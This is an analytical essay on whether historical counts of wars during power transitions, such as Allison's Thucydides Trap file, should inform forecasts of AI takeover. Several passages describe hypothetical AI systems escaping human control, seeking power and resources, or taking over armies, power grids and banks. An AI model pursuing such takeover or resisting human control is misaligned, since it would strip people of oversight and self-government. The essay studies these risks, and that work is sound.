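# How much should the historical record of power transitions inform forecasts of AI takeover?

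## Power transitions, base rates and AI takeover

A power transition is a period in which one state or other actor (the rising power) catches up with or overtakes the leading one (the ruling power). In the mid-seventeenth century, for example, the Dutch Republic led the world in trade and England was building the fleet to challenge it. The *Thucydides's Trap Case File*, from a project led by the political scientist Graham Allison at Harvard's Belfer Center, lists sixteen cases from the past five hundred years in which a major rising power threatened to displace a major ruling one. Twelve of them ended in war. The project is named after the Greek historian Thucydides, who attributed the war between Athens and Sparta to the rise of Athens and the fear this caused in Sparta.

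The idea of a Thucydides Trap has a wide following outside universities. *Xi Warns Trump of 'Thucydides' Trap'* (de Guzman, 2026) reports that in May 2026 Xi Jinping asked Donald Trump whether the United States and China could overcome a drift toward war. In Washington that September, Xi said that the trap "can be overcome". Gerui Wang considered this perhaps the most consequential line of the visit in *How US and China can nimbly escape the Thucydides Trap* (2026).

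People who study war, forecasting and AI disagree about nearly every step in applying the historical count to AI. The argument is that humans hold the leading position on Earth, AI systems are gaining on them, and three out of four past shifts of that general kind ended in war. On that reasoning, a forecaster could take 75% as the chance of a violent conflict between humans and AI, or even as the chance that AI systems end up in charge.

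A base rate is how often an outcome occurred in a set of past cases, which a forecaster uses as a starting probability. If 30 of the last 100 flights on a route left late, the base rate for a delay is 30%. The set of past cases, here the 100 flights, is the reference class. The outside view means forecasting from the record of similar cases, and the inside view means forecasting from the details of the case at hand, such as today's weather or this particular crew. A war count is a tally of how many past power transitions ended in war, and the Harvard count gives a base rate of 12 in 16.

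AI takeover means that AI systems gain lasting control over the main sources of power against the will of humans, with or without violence. If AI systems came to run a country's army, power grid and banks, and nobody could switch them off or overrule them any longer, they would have taken over that country even if no one had died. Takeover is therefore a different event from human extinction, and the two can have very different probabilities. Freitas-Groff (2023), in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, collected historical comparisons for both. The averages came to somewhere between 0.03% and 4% for extinction by 2070, whereas the expected share of human resources under AI control was roughly 16–26%. (Freitas-Groff counts any such control as takeover, including control that leaves humans better off, so the concept is looser than the one above.)

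### The reference class problem

There are decent reasons to begin with the outside view. Freitas-Groff cites a 1993 essay by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo, who held that the outside view usually gives more realistic estimates than the inside view when people apply both with equal skill. In *Superforecasting*, Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner describe the best forecasters as starting from a base rate and then adjusting it. This evidence comes from questions that were eventually resolved, so the forecasts could be scored. It also applies only if the forecaster knows which set of past cases to consult.

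Forecasters often do not know which base rate to use, because one event belongs to many classes with different base rates and the data do not determine which class is right. John Venn described this difficulty, called the reference class problem, in 1866. Hans Reichenbach, a philosopher of science, later advised using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. Hájek (2007) argued in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that the problem arises on all the main accounts of probability, although some philosophers had regarded it as a difficulty only for those who define probability as frequency.

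Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, illustrate the problem with a rodeo at which some of the crowd got in without paying. Ten of the people there are former Boy Scouts, and nine of them paid. Three are Canadians, and two of them paid. Alfred is a Canadian former Boy Scout. The rate among former scouts gives him a 10% chance of having sneaked in, and the rate among Canadians gives him a 33% chance. Reichenbach's advice to use the narrowest class with reliable statistics does not settle the matter, because neither group contains the other and Alfred is the only Canadian former Boy Scout there. In symbols, an event $e$ belongs to two classes $S_1$ and $S_2$, neither inside the other, and $\Pr[F \mid S_1] \neq \Pr[F \mid S_2]$ for some outcome $F$. The data supply both of these rates but not $\Pr[F \mid e]$, the chance for Alfred himself.

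Narrowing the reference class also leaves fewer cases. Suppose an insurer wants to estimate the chance that a customer, Alice, will die within a year. No past customer is identical to Alice in every respect. The insurer can loosen the standard to customers of the same age, or of similar weight, or with similar illnesses. Each loosening adds cases but makes them less like Alice, and there are many ways to do it. A forecaster of AI takeover faces an extreme form of this trade-off, because the class "transfers of power from humans to AI systems" is empty. The forecaster has to widen the class to get any cases, and a class wide enough to include Portugal and Spain in the 1490s will also include many other events.

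Roth and Tolbert show how to reduce disagreement between models when people make many predictions at once. Suppose two models predict which of a hospital's patients will return within twelve weeks, and they fit the data equally well but disagree about a large number of patients. An analyst can check what happened to those patients and find that at least one model is wrong about the group. Correcting that model and repeating the procedure shrinks the disagreement. As Roth and Tolbert stress, this doesn't help with a single forecast. AI takeover is essentially a single forecast, because there is no large set of comparable cases on which to check whether the war count or some rival class predicts better.

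Critics of the outside view complain that it can lead to "reference-class tennis", in which each side cites its favourite reference class and the argument ends where it would have ended without any statistics. Freitas-Groff finds the complaint informative but not very damaging. Some classes are more plausible than others, the spread of their rates is still some evidence of what range is reasonable, and the exercise shows which comparison a person must rely on to reach a high or low number. This seems right, but judging that one class is more plausible than another requires knowing how AI systems differ from historical powers such as the Hapsburgs, so forecasters already use the inside view when they pick the cases.

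### Three shifts of power

Part of the confusion about the war count comes from running together three different pairs of rivals.

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) use the Thucydides Trap to describe ordinary rivalry between states, in which one state's growing strength alarms others. AI may change which states are stronger by transforming economies and armies. The concern is that a declining power will start a preventive war to avoid facing a stronger rival later. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) note that states have done this before when they feared a rival's decisive advantage. They see reasons to doubt that it will happen again, since the United States and China both have nuclear weapons and many policymakers still dismiss superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) as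 science fiction. They think the danger would grow if one side could see that the other's AI systems were rapidly improving themselves.

A human–AI power shift is an increase in what AI systems can do and control relative to humanity as a whole. Rendall and colleagues distinguish this from the dangers of war and of being overtaken by a rival, which they consider familiar from earlier arms races, whereas losing control to machines would be new. They argue that a state with a decisive lead in AI might become the world's first ruler, but that an AI system that escaped control might take that position instead.

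Finally, a lab–state power shift occurs when an AI company gains power relative to a government. For example, a company's systems might do the work of an entire intelligence service, so that the government could neither match the company nor manage without it. A government using AI to tighten its control at home is a different concern, which Katzke and Futerman (2025) raise in *The Manhattan Trap*. They argue that a state project to build superintelligence could provoke a great-power war and, even if the project succeeded and its builders kept control of the system, could end liberal democracy in the United States.

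All sixteen pairs in the Belfer Center file consist of states or ruling dynasties. None includes a company, though the file's account of the Anglo-Dutch rivalry mentions the Dutch East India Company as part of the Dutch Republic's commercial strength. The count of wars therefore applies directly to China and the United States, but only by analogy to humans and AI systems or to companies and governments.

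The count could also inform forecasts of AI takeover indirectly. Rendall and colleagues argue that a race between states pressures each to cut corners on safety, which makes it more likely that someone will build a system nobody can control. If the historical record shows that rising and ruling powers tend toward hostility, it is evidence about how hard they will race. This argument doesn't depend on humans and AI resembling rival states such as Sparta and Athens.

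### Four views of the record

Some people would start from how often past power transitions led to war. The Belfer Center's page on Allison's book *Destined for War* calls war "the most likely outcome" when a rising power threatens to displace a ruling one, though it gives the book's aim as preventing war, not predicting it. A forecaster persuaded by this would start with a high probability of conflict between humans and AI, then adjust it for how that case differs from the historical ones.

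Others reject the count even for states. Graduate students and faculty at New York University have re-examined the Harvard file in a replication study. If the file's coding or choice of cases proves unsound, there is no reliable rate to apply to any other subject.

Other researchers ask why wars happen instead of counting past cases. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein (2025) observes that most conflicts end in a bargain, because war destroys things both sides want, but argues that the usual obstacles to a bargain would be especially severe between humans and AI systems.

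The remaining position still takes the outside view but uses different reference classes. Freitas-Groff looks at what happened to other species when a far more intelligent one appeared, how often major inventions transformed society, and how much governments and corporations control compared with individuals.

These positions partly overlap. Goldstein accepts that shifts of power are a major cause of war and uses historical examples to support this, and a forecaster can average several reference classes, including the war count. The camps differ in how they answer a few questions about the evidence.

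The project's coding of at least one case is open to question. The Belfer Center codes Portugal and Spain in the late fifteenth century as "no war" because the Treaty of Tordesillas divided their overseas claims in 1494. But Castile, Aragon and Portugal had fought one another for five years in the 1470s. A coder who dated Spain's rise from 1469, when the marriage of Ferdinand and Isabella joined the two Spanish crowns, would include that war.

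How Allison's team selected its cases matters as much as how it coded them. Historians remember the rivalries that ended in war. A peaceful transition may never have seemed to anyone like a threat of displacement, so it could be missing from the sixteen cases, which would make the rate of war too high. This is selection bias, where a case's outcome affects whether it enters the sample.

There are so few cases that recoding one moves the rate by about six percentage points. The cases are also not independent of one another. The Hapsburgs appear as the rising power against France and as the ruling power against the Ottoman Empire. Counting these as two separate trials overstates the evidence, because the wars overlapped in time and the French king sought an alliance with the Ottoman sultan against the Hapsburg emperor during them.

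Even if the count withstands these objections, the arrival of powerful AI may not belong in the same class. The rivals in the sixteen pairs had territory, cities, treasuries and populations they wanted to protect, and AI systems might have none of these. Goldstein restricts the argument to AI with roughly human-level power, reasoning that models of war stop applying when one side is overwhelmingly stronger, as when a person steps on an anthill. The history of war is therefore less useful to a forecaster who expects AI to pass through that level quickly than to one who expects it to stay there for decades.

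A chance of war may not translate into a chance of takeover, because the case file records whether the two sides fought, not who came out on top. The Anglo-Dutch wars of 1652–74 are among the twelve cases that ended in war, but Dutch dominance at sea survived them. Spain and Portugal are among the four peaceful cases, yet the Treaty of Tordesillas gave Spain by far the better share of the Americas.

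## The case for starting from the record of wars

Someone who starts from the record of wars relies on two claims, that rising and ruling powers have usually fought and that forecasters do better when they begin with the outside view. Political scientists have tested the first claim with several counts, and psychologists have tested the second on thousands of volunteers.

### How the Harvard project built its file

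Allison's team set out to find every case since 1500 in which a rising power threatened to displace a major ruling power. According to the Belfer Center's *Resources and Methodology*, the researchers began with broad histories, such as Paul Kennedy's *The Rise and Fall of the Great Powers*, and with surveys by the political scientists Robert Gilpin and Jack Levy. They noted every rivalry between a rising and a ruling power in these books, then compared the books' accounts with leading works on each rivalry. Where historians differed significantly, the team followed *The New Cambridge Modern History*.

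This procedure limits how far the team's own theory could shape the list. If Allison had decided for himself which powers were rising, he might have noticed the ones that went on to fight and overlooked the others. Historians who wrote for other purposes are safer judges. (Gilpin is a less neutral choice, since his book is itself a theory of how uneven growth leads to war.)

The team used "rising" and "ruling" as historians normally do, without a formula, and emphasized rapid shifts in relative economic and military strength. A power could rule a region, as the Hapsburgs did in continental Europe, or a domain, as Britain did at sea. The Belfer Center acknowledges that scholars have no agreed measure of national power. A state's ability to get its way rests on its GDP but also depends on its technology, the competence of its government and its skill at diplomacy.

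The project defines war more precisely, as a conflict with at least 1,000 deaths a year. This standard comes from the Correlates of War Project, a widely used database of conflicts. The Cold War counts as peaceful because the American and Soviet militaries never fought each other openly, although the two countries backed opposite sides in Korea, Vietnam and Afghanistan.

| Period | Ruling power | Rising power | Outcome |
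|---|---|---|---|
| Late 15th century | Portugal | Spain | **No war** |
| Early 16th century | France | Hapsburgs | Hapsburg–Valois Wars, 1519–59 |
| 16th–17th centuries | Hapsburgs | Ottoman Empire | Ottoman–Hapsburg wars, between 1526 and 1699 |
| Early 17th century | Hapsburgs | Sweden | Thirty Years' War (Swedish part, 1630–48) |
| Mid-to-late 17th century | Dutch Republic | England | Anglo-Dutch Wars, 1652–74 |
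| Late 17th to mid-18th century | France | Great Britain | Four wars between 1689 and 1763 |
| Late 18th to early 19th century | Great Britain | France | French Revolutionary and Napoleonic Wars, 1792–1815 |
| Mid-19th century | France, United Kingdom | Russia | Crimean War, 1853–56 |
| Mid-19th century | France | Germany | Franco-Prussian War, 1870–71 |
| Late 19th to early 20th century | China, Russia | Japan | Sino-Japanese War, 1894–95; Russo-Japanese War, 1904–05 |
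| Early 20th century | United Kingdom | United States | **No war** |
| Early 20th century | United Kingdom, with France and Russia | Germany | First World War, 1914–18 |
| Mid-20th century | Soviet Union, France, United Kingdom | Germany | Second World War, 1939–45 |
| Mid-20th century | United States | Japan | Second World War, 1941–45 |
| 1940s–1980s | United States | Soviet Union | **No war** |
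| 1990s to present | United Kingdom, France | Germany | **No war** |

Allison's team says it sought "the entire universe of cases" and not a representative sample. If the file really contains every case, 75% is the actual rate of war among them, and the usual worries about selection bias do not arise. The team cites a standard handbook of political methodology for this point.

The team claims only to have "attempted" to include every case, and a second phase of the project is looking for more, including regional rivalries and contests between lesser powers. Its argument is that power transitions lead to wars, not that most wars come from power transitions. Of the 95 wars between states since 1816 in the Correlates of War data, only six meet the team's criteria.

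In an appendix to *Destined for War*, Allison concedes that his sixteen cases are too few to establish a statistical law. He still draws a probability from them. In the Belfer Center's *The Thucydides Trap*, a 2015 article about the United States and China, he wrote that "judging by the historical record, war is more likely than not." The same article grants that every case is unique, and recalls that the Harvard historian Ernest May taught students to reason from the past by dividing a sheet of paper into two columns, "Similar" and "Different", and putting at least half a dozen entries in each. Allison's position is consistent if a forecaster starts from a probability of 12 in 16 and uses May's two columns to adjust it.

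The tally also persuades people because the individual histories resemble one another. Prussia had a third of France's population in 1820 and almost four-fifths of it by 1870. Its iron and steel production rose from half of France's to more than France's in ten years. French leaders thought they could still beat Prussia but might not be able to later, so when Bismarck provoked them they declared war, and lost. In 1914 many German leaders wanted to fight Russia soon because they expected the Russian army to outnumber theirs by three to one in 1917. In 1630 the rising power, Sweden, struck first. A Hapsburg general planned a Baltic fleet that he considered defensive, but King Gustavus Adolphus took it as the start of an attack on Sweden and invaded Germany.

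In all three cases one side fought because it feared what the other would be able to do later. The Belfer Center finds this fear among monarchies, republics and dictatorships, and in armies with pikes as well as armies with aircraft. A defender of the count can argue that a pattern that held through so many changes in government and weaponry might also hold when one of the rivals is an AI.

### Organski, Kugler and the comparison group

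The Harvard file has no comparison group of cases without a power transition, so it can't show whether transitions raise the chance of war or whether great powers simply fought often in those centuries. They did fight often. Houweling and Siccama (1992), in *Escalation to world war*, cite Levy's finding that 64 wars between 1495 and 1975 had a great power on each side, or about one every seven or eight years.

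An older line of research does have a comparison group. *The War Ledger* (Organski and Kugler 1981) sets out a theory that A. F. K. Organski developed in the 1950s. He was replying to the balance-of-power view, in which peace lasts while the great powers are about equally strong, because none can count on winning, and a power that pulls ahead attacks the others.

Organski and Kugler expected nearly the opposite. On their account, the strongest country and its supporters shape the international order and take most of the benefits. While that country is far ahead, no challenger can realistically hope to replace it, so peace holds. The danger of war comes at parity, when a challenger has become roughly as strong as the leader, and especially when the challenger overtakes it.

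In this theory, a challenger must be dissatisfied as well as strong for war to break out. Countries that became powerful after others had set the rules are often dissatisfied. They want "a place to which they feel their increasing power entitles them", but the leading country will usually give up only a small part of its advantages. Organski and Kugler therefore expected the challenger to start the war, even while it was still the weaker side. They also thought that national power comes mostly from internal growth in population, economic productivity, and the government's ability to mobilise both. If so, the leading country can do little about a fast-growing rival by finding new allies.

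They tested the theory on contests between the strongest powers from 1860 to 1980. War broke out in none of the 4 cases where one side was far stronger, none of the 6 where the sides were about equal but neither overtook the other, and 5 of the 10 where one side overtook the other. That last rate is lower than Harvard's 75%, but the test is better evidence that transitions matter, since all the wars came in the cases with overtaking.

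The five entries come from at most four wars, so the evidence is thinner than "5 of 10" suggests. *War Ledger Data, 1870-1974* (Organski and Kugler 1986) lists the major conflicts used: the Franco-Prussian War, the Russo-Japanese War and the two world wars. Each entry in the table is a pair of rivals in a given period, so one war can account for several entries. The world wars probably did, because each set several great powers against one another.

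Houweling and Siccama repeated the test on a longer period, from 1816 to 1975. They divided it into eight stretches of roughly twenty years and, for each stretch, paired every major power with every other. They then sorted the pairs using an existing index of national capabilities. A pair was equal if the two shares of capability differed by less than 20%, and unequal otherwise. Pairs in which one power overtook the other formed their own group. For each pair, they checked whether the two powers fought each other in that stretch. They ran the test on all major powers, and again on only the three or four strongest.

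| Wars out of all pairs | Organski and Kugler, 1860–1980 | Houweling and Siccama, top three or four powers, 1816–1975 | Houweling and Siccama, all major powers, 1816–1975 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One side far stronger | 0 of 4 | 2 of 12 | 17 of 75 |
| About equal, no overtaking | 0 of 6 | 1 of 7 | 4 of 18 |
| One side overtakes the other | 5 of 10 | 8 of 17 | 12 of 26 |

The rate of war with overtaking is close to half in every column, but the rate without it varies. Organski and Kugler found no wars without overtaking, whereas among all major powers, 21 of the 93 pairs without overtaking (23%) went to war. Overtaking roughly doubled the frequency of war in the widest set and tripled it among the strongest powers (47% against 16%). That is a large effect, though much smaller than in the original table.

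Houweling and Siccama also asked whether a top power that took part in a transition fought any other top power, including ones outside the pair. Of 20 such states, 14 (70%) did, compared with 2 of 8 states that were not in a transition. The 70% figure is near Harvard's because it also counts wars outside the pair. A forecaster estimating the chance that the rising and ruling powers fight each other should use a figure closer to 47%. The 70% figure is more relevant to the chance that a transition is accompanied by any great-power war.

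Houweling and Siccama call their own design "rather primitive", mainly because no theory predicts how soon after an overtaking a war should come, so their choice of twenty years is a convention. They also raise the possibility that transitions only make states ready to fight, and that some other event has to trigger the war.

The three counts are also not independent, and they agree partly because they include the same few wars. All four wars in Organski and Kugler's data are in the Harvard file too, and Houweling and Siccama cover the same era. Still, researchers who used different definitions got similar answers, which makes it less likely that the pattern comes from one team's definitions.

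### Why begin with a base rate at all

Even a sound count would be of little use if forecasters did better by studying the case in front of them. Kahneman and Lovallo's 1993 essay gives a well-known example of how studying only the case at hand can mislead forecasters. Kahneman once belonged to a group in Israel that was writing a school curriculum on decision making. The members estimated that it would take 18 to 30 months. Then someone asked the group's curriculum expert how similar teams had done. He recalled that about 40% had never finished, and that none of the rest had taken less than seven years. The group finished eight years later. The expert had known this record but had not thought of it when making his own estimate.

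There is also a simple mathematical reason to start from the base rate. Forecasters often measure accuracy with the Brier score, the squared gap between the probability someone gave and what happened, with 1 for an event that occurred and 0 for one that did not. Lower is better. Suppose that an event happens in a share $r$ of cases and that a forecaster knows nothing to distinguish one case from another, so gives the same probability $p$ every time. The expected score is

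$$r(1-r) + (p-r)^2.$$

The forecaster can't change the first term. The second is zero only when $p = r$, so the base rate is the best available forecast. If wars follow 75% of transitions, a person who always answers 75% has an expected score of about 0.19, and one who always answers 50% gets 0.25. A person who finds war hard to imagine and always answers 10% gets 0.61. Allison warns of this mistake when he writes that people in 1914 thought a world war was inconceivable.

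The formula applies only if the next case comes from the same class as the earlier ones, so someone who rejects the comparison between AI systems and rising states can accept the mathematics and still ignore the 75%.

The best experimental evidence comes from a forecasting tournament that IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, ran from 2011 to 2015. Tetlock's team recruited thousands of volunteers to put probabilities on several hundred questions about world affairs. The team randomly assigned some of them to a forecasting course that took about an hour and gave others no training. The course taught people to look for reference classes, and also covered common biases and ways of combining estimates. In *Superforecasting*, Tetlock and Gardner report that the course improved accuracy by roughly 10% over a tournament year.

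A 10% improvement is impressive for an hour's work, but it is modest in size, lowering a Brier score of 0.20 to 0.18. The whole course produced that improvement, so nobody can tell how much of it came from comparison classes. The experiment supports looking for a base rate along with other good habits, but it is much weaker evidence for staying close to that rate when the details of a case suggest a different probability.

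The questions were very different from a question about AI takeover. Forecasters predicted, for instance, whether a country would leave the eurozone or whether a particular leader would fall from power by some date. Most deadlines were between a month and a year away, and forecasters learned how they had done and could improve. Tetlock's earlier research found that experts' accuracy declined toward chance when they looked about five years ahead, and many forecasts about AI takeover extend further than that.

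A supporter of the outside view can fairly answer part of this by pointing out that some tournament questions also lacked an exact precedent. No country had left the eurozone, but countries had left other currency unions, and a forecaster could start from those. On this view, an event usually seems unprecedented because someone has defined the reference class too narrowly. The reply works well when the wider class shares whatever makes the outcome likely or unlikely. Countries in other currency unions also had banks, debts and voters. It is harder to say whether rising states and AI systems have as much in common, and no tournament result helps answer that.

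### Who has applied the count to AI

Explicit uses of 12 in 16 as a starting probability for AI takeover are hard to find. Writers on AI who mention the Thucydides Trap tend to use the idea without the number, and most mean a conflict between states. *Superintelligence Strategy* uses the term this way, and Rendall and colleagues likewise cite analysts since Thucydides on uneven growth as a cause of war between states. *AI takeoff and nuclear war* discusses a state that is about to build a superweapon and cannot convincingly promise not to use it. That failure of trust is "the main mechanism behind expecting war in the case of the Thucydides Trap".

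Goldstein comes closest to the argument from the count, because the two sides in that work are humans and AI systems. Goldstein explains why a declining power might attack before it falls behind, adds that "this dynamic is often called 'The Thucydides Trap'", and applies it to humans facing AI systems that keep improving. But Goldstein's argument depends on why shifts of power cause wars, not on the share of past shifts that ended in war. Freitas-Groff's *AI Reference Classes* (2023) does calculate base rates for AI, but from classes such as other suggested causes of extinction.

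People could therefore argue from the count of wars to AI takeover, but nobody has really worked out that argument in print. The best material for it is what Allison, Organski and Kugler wrote about states.

Allison's 2015 article discusses a 1907 memorandum by Eyre Crowe, an official in the British Foreign Office. Crowe argued that Britain should worry more about Germany's capabilities than its conduct, because a Germany with the strongest army in Europe and a navy to match would endanger the British Empire whatever its government intended. If Crowe was right, a forecaster could apply the war count to AI without knowing what goals AI systems will have. Humans would have reason to fear any system able to overpower them, and Allison treats the ruling power's fear as a major cause of war.

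Theories of power transition also treat the rising power's dissatisfaction as a cause of war. Allison gives weight to its sense that it deserves more, and Organski and Kugler consider dissatisfaction necessary for war. On their theory, AI systems content with their position could overtake humanity without a war. Goldstein notes that scholars in this tradition think a rising power with a productive trading relationship may have less reason to demand new terms. He nevertheless expects AI systems to want more than humans give them, because more power and resources help with almost any goal. How to adjust the historical rate of war therefore depends on a judgement about AI that the record of wars cannot provide. A forecaster who agrees with Goldstein can keep the rate or even raise it, while one who expects developers to build AI systems that are satisfied with human control should reduce it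 a great deal.

A defender of the count also has to be careful about what the rates are conditional on. Houweling and Siccama's 47% is the rate of war once one power overtakes another. A forecaster who gives AI systems a 40% chance of overtaking humanity in the next twenty years would therefore put the chance of an overtaking followed by war at about 0.40 × 0.47, or 19%. Harvard's condition is looser, because a rising power only has to threaten to displace the ruling one. Its file includes the Soviet Union, whose economy never overtook America's, though the economist Paul Samuelson had once projected that it would.

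The 75% figure doesn't cover a fixed period either. Houweling and Siccama counted wars within stretches of about twenty years, whereas the Harvard team followed each rivalry for as long as it lasted. One of the team's cases, the wars between the Hapsburgs and the Ottoman Empire, ran from 1526 to 1699. A forecaster who used 75% as the chance of a war between humans and AI by the 2040s would be applying to two decades a rate that includes a case lasting more than 170 years.

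## The case that the record misleads even about states

A forecaster who starts from 75% and adjusts it for AI assumes that 75% is about right for states. Many political scientists doubt that. In *Roundtable XII-2*, DiCicco, Chong and colleagues (2020) debated a book-length critique of Allison by the political scientist Steve Chan. Jack Levy, a participant whose survey of great-power wars had helped Allison's team find its cases, called Chan's book the most thorough critique of Allison so far and said that Allison's argument had carried less weight with scholars.

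### Who was rising and who was ruling

The Harvard file includes pairs of states in which a rising power threatened to displace a ruling one. The New York University team that replicated the project complains that Harvard's researchers never gave "ruling" or "rising" a formal definition that another coder could apply. A rising power might be defined, for instance, as one whose share of great-power output has grown by half in thirty years. Without such a definition, two careful people can read the same history and label the states differently.

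Scholars disagree about how to classify Russia in the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05. Harvard's researchers treat Russia as a ruling power and Japan as the rising one. In *Thucydides' Trap* (2019), a commentary for RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, Chan objects that both countries were rising, so the war doesn't fit the theory. In *The Past and Future of War*, the political scientist Richard Ned Lebow classifies Russia as neither ruling nor rising. He lists it as a great power since 1721, but only one of several. The disagreement has little effect on Harvard's total, because the same entry also covers Japan's war with China in 1894–95 and would still include a war if Russia were dropped.

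Chan also asks why Sweden's challenge to the Hapsburgs is on the list when Prussia's challenge to Austria, which led to war in 1866, is not. The Belfer Center assigns each case a "domain", and Sweden's is "land and sea power in northern Europe". Leadership of the German lands looks like a domain of much the same size. The omission does seem arbitrary, but it doesn't exaggerate the danger of transitions, because 1866 was a war. So was the Spanish-American War of 1898, another of Chan's missing cases, in which a rising United States beat a declining Spain. Adding both would raise the rate. (Chan says the Crimean War is missing too, but it is the eighth case in the file.)

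Allison's last case, from the 1990s, has Britain and France as ruling powers and Germany as the rising one, with no war. Chan (2021), in *Why Thucydides’ Trap Misinforms Sino-American Relations*, argues that if this case counts, so should China's overtaking of Britain, France, Russia and Japan over roughly the same years, and Japan's overtaking of Britain, France and the Soviet Union. None of these led to war. Chan concludes that Allison under-reports peaceful transitions and so inflates the link between transitions and war.

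Allison could reply that a country can fall behind in GDP without anyone threatening to take its place, as France did when Japan's economy outgrew its own. The same reasoning seems to apply to Britain in the 1990s, because it is hard to see what position Germany threatened to take from it. A consistent coder would have to remove Germany, which raises the rate of war, or include the other economic overtakings, which lowers it, perhaps by a lot.

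Lebow and the classicist Daniel Tompkins, writing in Washington Monthly, single out Japan and the United States in 1941. Japan's output was about one eleventh of America's, and they find it "ludicrous" to describe such a country as a rising power about to displace the leader. On their account, Japan attacked because the United States had cut off its oil and scrap metal, and because Japanese leaders imagined that a successful blow at Pearl Harbor would leave them free to act in the Pacific. Allison can answer that a state can rule a region without ruling the world, and that Japan was trying to dominate Asia. That answer keeps the case in his record by stretching the category. If a country with an eleventh of its rival's output can threaten to displace it, a coder could say the same of almost any state that attacks a stronger one, and would then be using the attack itself as evidence of the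 threat.

Researchers can even disagree about which of two states was rising. Harvard's researchers list Germany as the rising power in both world wars. Chan points out that Germany was stronger than Russia in 1914 and stronger than the Soviet Union in 1941, and argues that it attacked each time to stop a weaker neighbour from catching up. Harvard's own history of 1914 fits Chan's argument, because it describes German leaders dreading the army Russia would have by 1917. The objection undermines the labels more than the underlying idea, since in Chan's account a shift of power still comes before the war.

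The Peloponnesian War, the original example of the Thucydides trap, has the same problem. Lebow and Tompkins argue in Washington Monthly that Athens was no upstart, because it had been extending its influence over islands and coastal towns for fifty years, and that Sparta was not dominant, because Persia was. They add that Thucydides never called the war inevitable. They trace that word to a nineteenth-century translation they consider dubious, and read him as saying only that Sparta came under pressure to fight.

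A formula would take away some of this freedom, but different formulas produce very different histories. Chan mentions the Composite Index of National Capability, which draws on figures such as steel production, energy use and numbers of soldiers. According to that index, the Soviet Union overtook the United States just before disintegrating. Lebow describes another measure, GDP multiplied by population. By that measure, Russia was the leading power in Europe from the early 1700s until the United States passed it in 1895, and China passed the United States in the 1980s. But most people at the time thought that France led until 1815 and Britain after that. So the New York team's demand for a definition is fair, but meeting it would move the argument to the choice of formula.

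In practice, the share of cases that ended in war has been fairly stable. James MacDougall of the National War College, reviewing Allison's book in 2017, noted that the count by Harvard's Belfer Center had gone from 11 wars in 15 cases to 12 in 16, and that one peaceful case had replaced another between the 2015 article and the book. The New York University team listed 21 cases of its own, set aside three it considered mainly dynastic or religious, and found 12 wars in the remaining 18, or 67%. A similar exclusion from Harvard's list left 10 wars in 14 cases, or 71%.

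This agreement is weaker support than it looks, because the New York team was retracing Harvard's work and so would tend to find the same famous rivalries. Its exclusions were judgement calls too. When it recalculated Harvard's rate, it removed the case of France against the Hapsburgs but kept Sweden's part in the Thirty Years' War, for which the Swedish king raised money as the champion of the Protestants.

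### Twelve wars or none

Lebow's findings differ most from Harvard's. He tried to list every war between states from 1648 to 2008 that killed more than 1,000 people and involved at least one rising, great or dominant power. He counted 94 (93 in one passage), out of roughly 150 wars between states in that period. He then used historians' accounts to decide who started each war and why. In Washington Monthly, he and Tompkins report that none of the 94 resulted from a power transition.

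Much of the gap between twelve and none comes from definitions. Lebow calls a state dominant only if people at the time saw it as much stronger than the other great powers. Three states qualify: Spain until 1658, France from 1659 to 1815, and the United States since 1917. No state was dominant between 1815 and 1917, so no war in those years could count as one between a rising power and a dominant one. Lebow calls a state rising only while it is still seeking recognition as a great power. Once the other great powers accept it, it no longer counts as rising, however fast it keeps growing. Germany counts as a great power from its founding in 1871, so it is not a rising power in either world war.

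Applying his labels to Harvard's twelve wars gives the following.

| War | Belfer Center: ruling v. rising | Labels from Lebow |
|---|---|---|
| Hapsburg–Valois Wars | France v. Hapsburgs | Before 1648 |
| Ottoman–Hapsburg wars | Hapsburgs v. Ottomans | Mostly before 1648; from 1683, Hapsburgs rising, Ottomans declining |
| Thirty Years' War (Swedish part) | Hapsburgs v. Sweden | Before 1648 |
| Anglo-Dutch Wars | Dutch Republic v. England | Dutch great, England rising |
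| Anglo-French wars, 1689–1763 | France v. Britain | France dominant, Britain great |
| French Revolutionary and Napoleonic Wars | Britain v. France | Britain great, France dominant |
| Crimean War | France, Britain v. Russia | All great |
| Franco-Prussian War | France v. Germany | Both great |
| Japan's wars of 1894–1905 | China, Russia v. Japan | China weak or declining, Russia great, Japan rising |
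| First World War | Britain, France, Russia v. Germany | All great |
| Second World War, Europe | Soviet Union, France, Britain v. Germany | Soviet Union rising until 1941, the others great |
| Second World War, Pacific | United States v. Japan | United States dominant, Japan great |

None of the twelve pairs consists of a rising power and a dominant one. Some miss narrowly. Lebow ends Britain's rise in 1688, and the first of Harvard's Anglo-French wars began in 1689. In others the roles are reversed. Harvard's researchers treat Germany as rising and the Soviet Union as established in 1941, while Lebow's list has the reverse. Lebow's text also sometimes departs from his list. It calls Prussia a rising power in 1870, although the list makes it a great power from 1763.

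So both counts can be correct. Allison's team asked whether two strong states fought while one was gaining on the other. Lebow asked whether a rising power fought the single strongest state, and whether the shift of power between them caused the war. He finds only two wars between a rising and a dominant power, whatever the cause, and neither is in the Harvard file. One was the war that France began against Spain in 1648, which England joined. The other was the Korean War, which China entered in 1950 to protect its revolution and Manchuria.

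The figure of two looks too low even by Lebow's own labels. He lists the Hapsburgs as rising until 1714, and they fought dominant France in the War of the Spanish Succession. Prussia was still rising when it opposed France in the Seven Years' War. Lebow may be counting only wars that began when either the rising or the dominant power attacked the other. If so, he leaves out larger wars that drew both in, which are the wars power transition theorists care about most.

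Lebow's conclusion that shifts of power caused none of the 94 wars also depends on how he judges motives. He classifies 58% of the motives for war as standing, meaning a state's wish for rank and recognition, and only 18% as security. Fear of a growing rival counts as security, so under this classification it can explain few wars. But the two motives are hard to separate. Lebow lists both for the First World War, though he thinks standing mattered more. A historian who gave more weight to fear could attribute several of the same wars to shifts of power.

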